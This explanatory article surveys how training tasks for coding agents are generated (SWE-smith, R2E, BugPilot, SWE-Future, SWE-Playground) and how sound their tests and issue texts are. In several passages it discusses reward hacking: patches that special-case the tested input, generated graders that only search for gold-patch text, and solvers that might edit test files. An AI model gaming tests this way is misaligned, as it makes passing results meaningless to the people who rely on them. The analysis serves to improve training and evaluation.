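# Generated software-engineering tasks for training coding agents: how sound their tests are and how well they match real issues

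## What a training task for a coding agent consists of, and why tasks are generated

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It can search and open files, edit code, run terminal commands and run the project's tests. It receives a request in ordinary language, often a bug report, and returns a set of changes to the code. AI companies and academic groups train these models on large collections of practice tasks and use automatic tests, rather than human reviewers, to check whether each attempt succeeded.

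The first collections of training tasks came from the public history of open-source projects. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training environments, describes a second wave, in which developers synthesize the tasks. For example, a program or a language model adds a bug to working code or removes parts of it. A generated task can cost a few cents, and a single dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of tasks. However, the tests may reward wrong solutions, and agents may learn habits that help only on generated tasks.

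### What the agent does

Developers keep a project's code and its past versions in a directory called a repository. Software called a scaffold connects the model to the repository. It defines the tools, runs each command the model chooses and feeds the output back. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) calls one complete run of this loop a rollout, and the full record of its commands, outputs and reasoning a trajectory. The run normally ends when the model submits a patch, which lists the lines to add to the code and the lines to delete. In the trajectories that *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) collected for training, the agent took 29 actions on average.

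### The parts of a task

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. One of its functions, `kernS`, turns a piece of text into an algebraic expression, and a user reported that it crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Python had tried to read a variable named `kern` before any line had given it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) prints this case as an example of a good task, and it has all the usual parts:

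- The issue text is the user's report, with the code that triggers the crash and the error message.
- The starting code is SymPy as it stood before the repair.
- The gold patch is the repair that SymPy's developers made, which the task stores as its reference solution.
- The fail-to-pass test contains a line that the developers added with the repair. It asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`, so it fails on the starting code and passes once the gold patch is in.
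- The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They catch a patch that cures the crash but breaks something else.
- The environment is a container, a sealed package that holds the code, the right versions of Python and of every library SymPy needs, and the program that runs the tests.

The agent sees the issue text and the starting code, but not the gold patch or the tests. The prompt that Yang and colleagues used describes a typical sequence of steps: find the relevant code, write a short script that reproduces the error, edit the source, run the script again, then think about edge cases. When the agent submits its patch, the grading program applies it to the starting code and runs both groups of tests. The attempt counts as solved only if every test passes, but the patch does not have to resemble the gold patch. In this example, the agent could give `kern` a value earlier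 or keep the program from reaching the line that reads it, and either repair would pass if the function then returned the right expression.

Most research in this area measures agents on three benchmarks, all made up of tasks in this format. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories, and a model's score is the share of tasks it solves. The gold patches change an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, and about 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

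SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after 93 software developers helped screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issue texts and unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company has stopped reporting scores on it because leading models had seen some of the solutions in training and many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests.

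*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The gold patches average 107 lines across four files, and written requirements fill gaps in the issue text. Top scores on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

### How a test result becomes a training signal

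In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a strong model (the teacher) attempts the tasks, and a weaker model (the student) learns to imitate the trajectories whose patches passed the tests. Yang and colleagues ran a teacher, mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17,906 times on 8,686 generated tasks. It solved the task in 36% of the attempts, which left 6,457 trajectories. They kept at most three per task, because they had seen that tasks the teacher solves repeatedly make the student worse. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the remaining 5,016. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points, to 40.2%.

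Reinforcement learning on test results needs no teacher. The model in training attempts each task itself, and an attempt is rewarded only if its patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the actions in rewarded attempts become more likely. Shen and colleagues point out that a weak model solves too few tasks to learn much this way, while a strong one can keep improving beyond the level of any available teacher. In the updated version of their 2025 survey, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu count 24 of 39 representative models from February 2025 to May 2026 that used this method.

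A faulty test probably does more harm in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the tests only select among attempts by a competent teacher, so a wrong patch that passes is one bad example among many decent ones, and even its trajectory may show sensible searching and editing. Shen and colleagues have evidence for this. They used no tests and kept a trajectory if its patch contained a large enough fraction of a reference patch's lines. At the scales they tried, how strictly they verified patches made very little difference to the trained model. That result does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the reward is the model's only signal of success. If a wrong patch passes, the algorithm reinforces whatever behavior produced it, and the model can repeat that behavior on the next task.

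### Why mined tasks are scarce and costly

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which the project's maintainers review and may merge. Researchers mine tasks from pull requests that already contain the needed parts. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed test files. They then ran the tests with and without the code change, and dropped every case in which the installation broke or no test went from failing to passing. About one pull request in forty remained.

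Yang and colleagues re-examined how SWE-bench had treated Flask, a Python framework for web applications. Of Flask's 2,434 pull requests, 107 had both a linked issue and new tests, and only 11 of those became tasks, because the rest did not yield a working environment. Each mined task needs the code as it stood on the day of the change, along with libraries from around the same time, and installation instructions that work for one version often fail for another. The 11 tasks took an estimated 38 hours of human labour. *MEnvAgent* (2026), which automates installation, calls this step the main bottleneck and reports that sorting out an old repository's dependencies can take several hours per task. Mined tasks also take up a lot of storage, since each usually gets its own container image. The 2,438 tasks of SWE-Gym, an early mined training set, fill about six terabytes.

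Tasks are scarce more because of the effort needed to build them than because of a lack of raw material. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used its own agent to do the installation work across GitHub's recent history. This turned 33.3 million pull requests into 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. The yield of 2.4% is close to that of SWE-bench, so the gain came from the larger pool and automatic installation. Some of the tasks are not purely mined. When a pull request's tests had no simple way to run, the agent could write its own, and 90,571 tasks use the pull request's title and description in place of a missing issue.

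### Building the environment first

Yang and colleagues reversed this order. They install one recent version of a repository, confirm that most of its tests pass, and then create as many bugs in it as they like, all of which share the one environment. To make the SymPy task this way, one would start from the working library and delete the line that assigns `kern` (deleting assignments is one of SWE-smith's methods), which would make an existing test fail. The deletion is the bug, undoing it is the gold patch, and a language model writes the issue text from the code change, the source of a failing test and the test output. No developer has to have made the mistake, reported it or written a test for it.

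On Flask, installation took ten minutes, a language model took 23 to propose 402 bugs, and running the tests took 14, which left 267 tasks. Yang and colleagues calculate this as 10.6 seconds per task, against 207 minutes for a mined one. The comparison slightly favors generation because it sets human hours against mostly machine time and leaves out the writing of issue texts, but correcting for this would not close the gap. The full SWE-smith dataset has 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. It cost about $1,360 and took one person 20 hours of work, although that budget covered issue texts for only about 10,000 of the bugs. Its environments take up 295 gigabytes.

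When it appeared in 2025, SWE-smith was about ten times the size of earlier training sets of its kind. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes roughly 800,000 tasks, sixteen times as many as SWE-smith, in more than nine programming languages. The Qwen team made them by putting bugs into environments that SWE-smith and similar projects had already built. SWE-Universe, also from the Qwen team, is a separate set with nearly the same number of tasks, all of them mined. Working environments have become the scarce input, so *Change2Task* (2026) aims to derive several different tasks from each one.

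Some generated tasks leave their tests visible to the agent. SWE-smith writes no new tests, so the failing tests are already in the repository, where the agent can find and run them. To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen team removed the test files that expose each bug.

### The standard acceptance check

Before a task enters a dataset, its makers run the tests twice. At least one test must fail on the broken code, and the failing tests must pass after the gold patch is applied. The second run rarely rules out an injected bug, because the gold patch only restores code that already passed the tests. Most rejections come from the first run. About half of SWE-smith's 100,000 candidate bugs broke no test, and Yang and colleagues discarded them.

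The check therefore runs the tests on only two versions of the program. Training then uses the same tests to grade thousands of other versions written by agents, and the check doesn't show that the incorrect ones will fail. A patch to `kernS` that recognised the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returned the expected answer for that input alone would satisfy the added test line, but the function could still crash on similar fractions. Chen and colleagues found a cruder version of this problem in some of the grading scripts their agents wrote, which never ran the program and only searched the source files for the text of the gold patch. Such a script can pass the check because it distinguishes the broken code from the repaired code. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the environments, 85.0% of its scripts passed the two-run check, but only 77.8% also passed a detector for this kind of text search.

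The issue text plays no part in either run. If the SymPy report were replaced with a complaint about some other function, the task would still be accepted, though no agent could then tell what to repair. Chen and colleagues still found ambiguous descriptions in their finished dataset, as well as tests that did not match their descriptions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, adds a further stage for this reason. Several agents attempt each new task, and another agent then reads their trajectories to look for mismatches between the description and the grading, faults in the environment, and ways to cheat.

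Two test runs also don't show whether a task resembles real work: whether a developer would plausibly have made this mistake, or a user would plausibly have reported it in these words. Yang and colleagues recommend SWE-smith for training but not for evaluation, partly because its tests are visible and partly because nobody had yet thoroughly analysed how faithful its tasks are to real issues and pull requests.

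## Tasks made by breaking or transforming existing code

The easiest tasks to generate start from a working repository, because the task maker only has to produce a version in which something is wrong or missing. Methods differ in whether a program, a language model or an agent makes the change, whether the damage is deliberate, and where the grading tests come from.

A small function shows the differences. It is invented, but many utility libraries contain something like it:

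```python
def chunk(items, size):
    """Split a list into consecutive pieces of length `size`."""
    if size < 1:
        raise ValueError("size must be at least 1")
    return [items[i:i + size] for i in range(0, len(items), size)]
```

Suppose the library's developers wrote one test for it:

```python
def test_chunk():
    assert chunk([1, 2, 3, 4], 2) == [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
```

With five items and a size of 2, the last piece the function returns has only one item. The docstring (the description under the function's name) doesn't cover that case, and neither does the test.

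### SWE-smith's five ways of breaking code

To insert bugs for SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues give OpenAI's language model o3-mini one function or class and tell it to rewrite the code with a logical bug that will break existing tests. Each prompt includes three random suggestions from a list of nine, such as mishandling an empty input or starting a loop at 1 instead of 0. The prompt forbids syntax errors and changes to the function's signature. It also forbids comments that point to the bug, which the model otherwise tends to write.

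In `chunk`, starting the loop at 1 changes a single character:

```python
    return [items[i:i + size] for i in range(1, len(items), size)]
```

The function now returns `[[2, 3], [4]]`, so the existing test fails and the change qualifies as a task. The model that writes the issue text also receives a real issue from SWE-bench Verified, whose style it should copy, chatty asides included. Yang and colleagues tell it to show how to reproduce the problem, but not to explain the cause or name the test that failed. The result might read:

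> chunk() loses the first element of my list. chunk([1, 2, 3, 4], 2) gives me [[2, 3], [4]], but I expected [[1, 2], [3, 4]].

This report is clear, and almost any competent repair will pass. But it leaves open how to handle leftover items, so an agent could replace the line with one that keeps only full pieces. That repair would satisfy both the report and the test, but a user with five items would lose the fifth. This is unlikely, because the easiest repair is to put the 0 back.

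In SWE-smith's rewriting strategy, Yang and colleagues delete a function's body, keep its header and docstring, and have the model reimplement the function from the rest of the file, without asking for a bug. If the new version breaks a test, it becomes a task. The model would probably implement a simple function like `chunk` correctly, which would produce no task. Longer functions often rest on assumptions missing from the docstring, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. Because the model replaces the whole body, the recorded change is long even when only one line is faulty.

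Fixed edits need no language model. A program converts a function into a syntax tree, a nested representation of its loops, conditions and expressions. It then applies one of 13 edits and converts the tree back into code. The edits include swapping the two branches of an if-else, turning a plus into a minus, shifting a constant by one, and deleting a loop or an assignment. For most edits, a filter first skips very simple functions by counting their conditions, loops and comparisons. Success depends heavily on the edit. Swapping if-else branches broke at least one test in 49% of attempts, while shuffling the methods in a class did so in only 2%, because method order rarely matters in Python.

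To make harder tasks, Yang and colleagues combine bugs that have each already broken a test, and the agent must repair all of them. They typically combine two to four bugs within one file, or two to five across several files in the same folder. A model that the team trained on human difficulty ratings estimated that 44% of the inserted bugs would take a developer less than 15 minutes to fix, against 5% of the combined ones. However, the issue text for a combined task can easily describe one bug and leave out another. These tasks have a median of 15 failing tests, and the model that writes the issue text is given the source code of only one, along with the code change and the test output.

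The last strategy undoes changes that developers made in the past. A model receives the old change and the current file, and rewrites the file as if the change had never happened. Reversing the old patch mechanically usually fails because the surrounding code has changed since. Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django, a web framework, this way and succeeded with 92. Of these, 84 broke exactly the same tests as the original task, and the other eight broke fewer because Django had since dropped some of the tests. About 30% of the pull requests undone for the dataset have a real issue attached. The rest of the repository has changed since users wrote those issues, so an issue may mention line numbers or behavior that no longer match.

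Yang and colleagues report these figures for each strategy. A candidate is a changed version of the code before testing, and the yield is the share of candidates that break at least one test.

| Strategy | Yield | Tasks | Cost per candidate | Failing tests (median) | Lines edited (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 4 | 3 |
| Rewrite from header and docstring | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 4 | 24 |
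| Fixed syntax-tree edits | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0.00¢ | 7 | 5 |
| Combine bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0.00¢ | 15 | 11 |
| Undo a pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 3 | 14 |

An appendix to the same paper gives higher medians for lines edited: 19 for combined bugs, 20 for undone pull requests and 7 for fixed edits, so the ranking of the strategies is more reliable than the exact counts.

The mix of tasks in the dataset depends on what each method costs and how many tasks it yields. Inserted bugs and fixed edits cost almost nothing and make up two thirds of the dataset, and the combined bugs are built from single-function bugs of the same kinds. Undone pull requests are the closest to what developers did, but they cost the most and supply fewer than one task in twenty. The inserted bugs are also less varied than the nine suggestions would suggest. Most of those that Yang and colleagues spot-checked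 were simple mistakes in variable assignments.

### Why a bug that breaks no test never becomes a task

Suppose the model had changed a different part of `chunk`:

```python
    return [items[i:i + size]
            for i in range(0, len(items) - size + 1, size)]
```

This version silently drops the last piece whenever it is incomplete. It is a worse bug than the earlier one, because a user might not notice the missing data for months. But the developers' test splits four items into pairs, which leaves no incomplete piece, so the test still passes and SWE-smith discards the candidate.

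The pipeline has little choice but to discard changes that fail no test. Without a failing test, the results would be the same for the broken program and a repaired one, so an agent that submitted an empty patch would pass every test and collect the reward. A task maker could write a new test for the lost items, but would first have to know that the change was a bug, and the pipeline has no other way of finding that out. Some candidates are harmless. If the model changed `size < 1` to `size < 0`, a size of 0 would get past the check, but Python's own `range` would raise the same type of error one line later. All the tests pass for this change, as they do for the one that loses data.

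The developers' tests therefore decide which bugs can become tasks. Yang and colleagues found that a smaller share of candidate bugs generally became tasks in repositories whose tests covered less of the code. The share was below a quarter in ten of the 128 repositories and above three quarters in 27. The team also discards any bug that makes the tests run longer than two minutes, which will remove many infinite loops and severe slowdowns.

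This selection is almost the opposite of how real bugs reach users. Maintainers normally run the tests before they merge a change, so a bug that breaks one seldom reaches users. Users mostly report bugs that the tests missed, and developers add a test when they fix the bug, as they did for SymPy's `kernS`. In Flask, for example, SWE-bench's 11 tasks come with 207 distinct tests, of which 15 fail in at least one task. SWE-smith's 267 Flask tasks come with 474 distinct tests, of which 422 fail in at least one task. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an agent that trains on SWE-smith works on far more of the codebase than it would with past pull requests. It also means that a typical SWE-smith bug is one that Flask's maintainers would have caught before release.

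### Having the agent write the function again

A method that writes its own tests can make tasks from functions that developers never tested. *R2E* (Repository to Environment; Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) removes a function from a repository and keeps a copy as a reference. The coding model must reimplement the function using its docstring and the rest of the repository. GPT-4 Turbo writes tests that run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The later training set R2E-Gym has a similar name but builds tasks by reverting developers' commits.

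The model that writes the tests only has to choose inputs, because the original code supplies the expected outputs. This makes valid tests easier to produce. For functions that depend only on code in their own file, 52% of these tests ran and passed on the original function, compared with 35% when the model also had to predict the outputs. For functions that depend on other files, the figures were 35% and 31%.

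Testing many real functions takes more than a list of inputs. Jain and colleagues give an example from TorchSig, a library for machine learning on radio signals, in which the function reads a folder of recordings. The model's test code creates a temporary folder with suitable files, calls both versions of the function, and compares the number of recordings they found and the size and starting position of each. A new implementation could pass these comparisons and still get some other property of a recording wrong.

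Before using any of these tests, Jain and colleagues run the original function against itself, so any failure must come from the test code. In about a quarter of the failures, the outputs did not match even though both sides ran identical code, because a correct comparison often requires comparing particular fields of the objects rather than checking whether the objects are equal. The team also measures branch coverage, the share of outcomes at each decision point that the tests reach. If coverage is low, the R2E project's code can generate more tests. Finally, a model expands the docstring using the tests and a record of actual inputs and outputs, and people review the result.

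For `chunk`, the expanded docstring takes the place of the issue text:

```python
def chunk(items, size):
    """Split a list into consecutive pieces of length `size`.

    Raise ValueError if `size` is less than 1.
    """
    # the agent writes the body
```

The tests could look like this, with `ref_chunk` as the stored original:

```python
def test_equivalence():
    for items, size in [([1, 2, 3, 4], 2),
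                        ([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2),
                        ([], 3)]:
        assert chunk(items, size) == ref_chunk(items, size)
    for f in (chunk, ref_chunk):
        with pytest.raises(ValueError):
            f([1, 2], 0)
```

These tests are better than the developers' single line and would catch the version that loses data, but they have two new flaws. The five-item test checks a rule that the docstring still doesn't state, so an agent that drops the odd item or pads the last piece to full length gets no reward despite following its instructions. The tests also accept a wrong replacement, even though they reach every branch of the original function. An agent can leave out the size check, and the test with size 0 still passes because `range` itself raises a ValueError. With a size of −1, this version returns an empty list where the docstring requires an error.

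Jain and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They write that docstrings may not specify corner cases, and they call branch coverage a "softer check". They recommend mutation testing, in which one plants small errors in the code and counts how many the tests catch. To limit the problems in their own work, they kept only 246 of 9,825 candidate functions, and their manual review removed functions with odd corner cases that a simple docstring could not describe. Such selection is practical for a benchmark like theirs, but hardly for a training set of 50,000 tasks.

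The method is now available in *Repo2RLEnv*, an experimental open-source package that turns repositories into training environments. Its `equivalence_tests` option extracts a Python function, has a language model write the comparison tests, and stores a gold patch that restores the original body. Another option, `mutation_bugs`, edits the syntax tree as SWE-smith does. Both options also follow SWE-smith in building the environment first. The package writes its tasks in Harbor, a format that several training programs can read, and uses automatic acceptance checks, whereas Jain and colleagues used people. Anyone with access to a repository, even a private one, can therefore create R2E-style tasks with a single command without reading the tests.

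### Bugs that an agent makes by accident

Most bugs appear by accident while a developer is trying to do something else, and Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce that situation in *BugPilot*. They place an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 in one of SWE-smith's 128 environments and tell it to choose, plan and build a new feature without breaking existing functionality. The feature must involve related changes in at least two files. They then run the project's existing tests, and if any fail, the broken repository becomes a task.

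According to the paper's overview of the method, an agent that adds a feature without breaking any tests must keep changing the code until one fails, so the bugs are not entirely accidental. However, the agent is never told to plant a bug, and Sonwane and colleagues found that training on these tasks gave slightly better results than training on bugs that the same agent had planted deliberately.

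In the library that contains `chunk`, the agent might decide to support data too large for memory. It rewrites the function to hand out one piece at a time, and adds a command-line option in another file that uses it to read from a stream:

```python
def chunk(items, size):
    """Yield consecutive pieces of length `size` from any iterable."""
    if size < 1:
        raise ValueError("size must be at least 1")
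    piece = []
    for item in items:
        piece.append(item)
        if len(piece) == size:
            yield piece
            piece = []
    if piece:
        yield piece
```

The pieces are correct, but the function now returns a generator, an object that produces them on demand. A generator never equals a list, so `test_chunk` fails. A model then writes the issue text from the output of the failed test:

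> chunk() no longer returns a list. chunk([1, 2, 3, 4], 2) should give [[1, 2], [3, 4]], but it returns a generator object.

Neither the text nor the test specifies what should happen to the new feature, so an agent can get the same reward for either of two patches. It could restore the old function, which passes the test but breaks the new option, because the old code calls `len` and a stream has no length. Or it could keep the new function under another name and have `chunk` return a list, as a careful developer probably would.

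The new version also contains a bug that nobody reported. A Python generator doesn't run until something reads from it, so `chunk(items, 0)` no longer raises its error when it is called. No existing test checks for this. A bug that breaks no test cannot become a task by itself, but it can be present in a task created for another reason, and a patch that doesn't fix it may still pass.

The feature added in a BugPilot task adds or changes an average of 206 lines of code and 233 lines of documentation, across about two edited files and two new ones. The average for SWE-smith is 9 lines of code in one file.

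Sometimes the feature contains no mistake. One of the nine example issue texts in Sonwane and colleagues' paper comes from Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses. The agent had added a category of technology terms. This broke an existing test that compares the library's categories with a fixed list, and the issue text reports an unexpected category. A developer who added that feature would have updated the list. The task still uses the old test, so a patch has to hide or remove the new category to pass.

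Another example comes from Pygments, which colors program code for display. One of its tests fails on purpose when the contrast of a color scheme improves, to remind developers to record the new value. The agent improved a contrast, and the issue text suggests changing how the test behaves. If the grader restores its own copy of the test and the recorded values, a patch can pass only by making the colors less readable again. Such cases show that a broken test is weaker evidence of a bug when the change that broke it was a sensible feature. The nine examples were chosen to illustrate different types of bug, so they cannot show how common these cases are.

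### Learning from old repairs

Each pull request that SWE-smith undoes gives at most one task, in the repository where the change took place. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gets around this limit by using old repairs to train a model that writes bugs, then running that model on new code. (This is a different group from the SWE-Universe team, whose first two authors have the same surnames.)

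They start with four existing collections containing more than 134,000 real issues and fixes. They drop changes that mostly affect comments, imports or formatting, balance the types of bug as far as the data allow, and inspect the selected patches by hand. This leaves 13,407 fixes from 688 repositories, none of which appears in SWE-bench Verified. They then train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to take each repaired file and produce the patch that would bring the old bug back. Because the model always sees the complete file, it has to learn where a bug might plausibly go as well as what it should look like.

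In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the small model describes the bug in words, and a separate model writes the patch. The description covers the location, the current behavior, the exact modification and its expected effect. Chen and colleagues present it to the second model as an ordinary editing request, without revealing that the result will be a bug, to reduce the influence of that model's own assumptions about typical bugs.

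The remaining steps, from running the tests to writing the issue text, are the same as SWE-smith's. To compare methods, Chen and colleagues gave each one up to five attempts at the same files and also rejected trivial changes by hand. SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable task for 94.0% of the targets, and the plain version did so for 72.6%. SWE-smith's rewriting strategy reached 72.2% at best, and BugPilot's features led to usable tasks much less often.

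These rates are not comparable with the yields in SWE-smith's table, which count single candidates rather than the best of five. The files also came from SWE-bench Verified, so developers had already repaired each one and tested the repair. Tests probably cover these files better than average, so more of a model's bugs would likely be discarded if it wrote them across a whole repository.

After 200 attempts per file, 88% of the model's usable patches were still distinct, although different patches can contain much the same mistake. The tasks are also difficult. Four recent models solved 17% to 37% of the SWE-at-Scale+ tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. A low solve rate can come from subtle bugs or from issue texts that leave out what the tests require, and these percentages don't distinguish between the two causes.

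A generated bug, however realistic, is kept only if it makes an existing test fail. Thousands of real repairs probably include some in which a developer fixed a loop that skipped the last few items. A model that had learned to reverse such repairs might well make `chunk` drop its incomplete last piece. That bug would be realistic, but `test_chunk` would still pass, so the bug would be discarded along with the harmless edits.

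## Tasks whose code, issue or tests are written by a language model

A bug that breaks no existing test can still become a task if someone writes a test for it. Suppose the developers of the library with `chunk` had once noticed that it dropped an incomplete last piece, and had repaired it without adding a test. Their repair is good evidence that the old behavior was wrong. A language model that reads the repair can supply the missing test:

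```python
assert chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2) == [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]
```

Some task makers have models write the request, the solution or an entire project. The more of a task the model writes, the less developer-written material there is to check the model's work against.

### Real commits with generated tests and issue texts

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) build tasks from commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history. Many commits have no linked issue, so this source is larger than the one SWE-bench used. By their count, it yields 8,135 problems, more than 2.5 times as many as GitHub issues do. They keep only small changes, with at most 100 edited lines in five files outside the tests, and use a model to help pick out the interesting ones.

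If a commit comes with tests that fail before it and pass after it, those become the task's tests. Otherwise, a model writes the tests after seeing the developers' repair. The repair shows the model what the program should do, as the original function does in R2E. It can also lead the model to test incidental details, such as the wording of an error message, which another correct repair might phrase differently. Generated tests must pass the same two-run check as SWE-smith's tasks.

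A model also writes the issue text. It tended to write generic descriptions when given little more than the code change, so Jain and colleagues also gave it the failing tests and their output before and after the repair. As in SWE-smith, the text should show the failure without revealing the solution or naming the tests. Because the model is given the tests, the issue will usually include what they require, but if several tests fail, the model may describe only the most informative one.

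Issues written by a language model that knows the fix sometimes give away the cause of the bug. One sample issue for Pillow, a Python image library, states that the thumbnail function calls `load` before `draft`. A user would more likely have noticed wasted memory or a wrongly sized thumbnail. Because the order of the calls is the cause, an agent that reads the issue has little left to investigate.

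Jain and colleagues also trim the developers' patches, which often contain unrelated tidying, so that they can measure how well a model finds the right place in the code. They try removing each change in turn and leave it out if the tests still pass. This can also remove code that handles cases no test covers.

### New problems inspired by a repository's code

The 2023 Magicoder paper introduced OSS-Instruct, a method that shows a language model a short piece of open-source code and asks it to invent a new programming problem inspired by that code, along with a solution. The code is meant to make the problems more varied than those a model would invent unaided. It does not have to contain a bug or be closely related to the finished problem.

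The `code_instruct` option in *Repo2RLEnv* applies this method to one repository at a time and adds tests that run in a container. Given `chunk`, the model might invent a function that splits a list into overlapping windows. The library has no such function, and so no developer-written code or tests for it, which means that whether a window at the end of the list may be incomplete depends on the model's own solution and tests. The project's release page doesn't say whether the model writes the tests before or after the solution. SourcePulse's *Repo2RLEnv by huggingface*, a summary of the project, lists `code_instruct` among four experimental options whose output quality may still change. The two options it lists as stable both mine pull requests.

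### Requests written from forecasts

A model may invent a problem that no maintainer would care about. In *SWE-Future*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by first forecasting what a project's developers will work on next. For 80 Python projects, they grouped issues and merged pull requests from before November 28, 2025 by recurring words, such as "callback" in the web framework Dash. They used a template to turn each large enough group into a forecast, for example that the developers would extend Dash's callbacks. Of 260 forecasts, 58.1% matched or resembled a pull request from the following six months.

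That percentage overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the forecasts are vague and the matching is generous. One forecast was that Prefect, a tool for scheduling data jobs, would gain new deployment features. It counted as a strong match for a pull request that let users resize the columns in a table of deployments. Another was that the developers of Click, a library for building command-line programs, would fix recurring failures in it. Forecasts like these may steer the model toward parts of a project where developers do a lot of work, but the model still has to invent nearly everything else about the task.

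The model then works in separate roles:

- A task writer reads the forecast and the current code, and writes the request without seeing any tests or solution.
- A test designer decides which behavior to check, and can reject a request that is too broad or already fulfilled.
- A patch writer turns this plan into tests and then writes the gold patch.
- A verifier applies the two-run check to a clean copy of the repository, and also runs selected checks on existing behavior.

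Zhao and colleagues report that the patch writer produces both the tests and the gold patch from the same plan, which doesn't support their description of the two as independently constructed. The existing barrier only keeps the request from revealing the hidden tests and the solution.

Their worked example, a Click task, shows the method at its best because a model found an inconsistency and Click's own code establishes the correct behavior. Click can match a user's input to a list of options, ignoring case. It accepts STRASSE for the German word "straße" because it compares the words with Python's `casefold`, which treats "ß" and "ss" as the same. But when a user types STRAS and asks the terminal to complete the word, Click uses the simpler `lower` and finds no match. The gold patch replaces `lower` with `casefold`, and the test checks that STRAS now leads to "straße".

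The test still covers little. It uses the same example as the request, so an agent that only replaced "ß" with "ss" would pass, even though `casefold` handles many other characters. For existing behavior, the task's record lists a static check instead of the expected run of Click's own tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their generated tests may be less precise than those written by long-term maintainers, especially for the 20 of their 200 tasks that involve refactoring, which should change the code without changing its behavior.

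### Whole projects written by models

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, a system that creates tasks without an existing repository. It first asks a model to propose software projects. The prompt requires each project to have several components, a text-based interface that a script can operate, precise input and output formats, and substantial algorithmic work, such as writing a parser or a compiler. It forbids high-level libraries for the core of the project, so the agent has to write the algorithms itself.

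A model then divides each project into tasks about the size of a pull request and writes a checklist for each one, listing the normal cases, edge cases and assertions to test. One agent sets up the files with empty functions. Another turns the checklist into tests, and can run them to check that they import the right files and produce the expected errors. The solving agent writes the code only after the tests are written. Because the test writer has no solution to look at, it can't copy a solution's mistakes or arbitrary details into the tests.

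Zhu and colleagues tell the test writer to be as strict as possible. The resulting tests allow so little deviation that a solver would rarely pass without seeing them, which is why it is allowed to read them. It is supposed to write its own checks from the task description first. When it finishes, the system restores the original test files, in case the solver has edited them, and then runs them.

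There is no gold patch to run beforehand, so a passing attempt both validates the task and supplies the training example. The next task builds on the code from that attempt, and its tests are adapted to that code. The solver therefore doesn't have to rework earlier code, but a misunderstanding in an early task can be built into every later one.

Once a project is complete, it can supply other kinds of tasks. An agent can inject a bug, which must break a test, as in SWE-smith. The agent can also alter the tests so that they no longer detect the bug, and the solver must write a test that exposes it. For the largest tasks, the system empties every function and asks the solver to rebuild the whole library. Passing all the tests in a single attempt was too hard, so Zhu and colleagues included the 28 library trajectories, out of 704 in total, in the training set without checking whether the code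 was correct.

### When the solution and the tests share a mistake

Suppose a model invents this request: "Add `call_with_retry(func, retries)`. It calls `func` and, if that raises an error, retries up to `retries` times." With `retries=3`, a function that always fails should run four times: the original call and three retries. The model takes the number to be a limit on all calls, and writes this solution:

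```python
def call_with_retry(func, retries):
    for attempt in range(retries):
        try:
            return func()
        except Exception:
            if attempt == retries - 1:
                raise
```

It then writes a test with the same idea in mind:

```python
def test_gives_up():
    calls = []

    def fail():
        calls.append(1)
        raise OSError

    with pytest.raises(OSError):
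        call_with_retry(fail, retries=3)
    assert len(calls) == 3
```

The test fails on the starting code, where the function doesn't exist, and passes once the solution is added, so the task clears the two-run check. An agent that reads the request correctly writes code that makes four calls to the function being retried and gets no reward, while an agent that makes the model's mistake gets the full reward. The mistake also means that with `retries=0` the stored solution never calls that function at all, and no test covers that case.

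Checking the solution against the test can still catch code that doesn't do what the model intended. If the model had meant to make three calls but a slip in the loop produced two, the test would have failed. This check can't reveal that the model misunderstood the request.

Writing the tests first doesn't remove this problem. LiteCoder, a pipeline that generates command-line tasks, writes the solution before the tests, while SWE-Playground writes the tests first. Tests written first can't copy details from a particular solution, but the order doesn't change how the model interprets the phrase "retries up to `retries` times".

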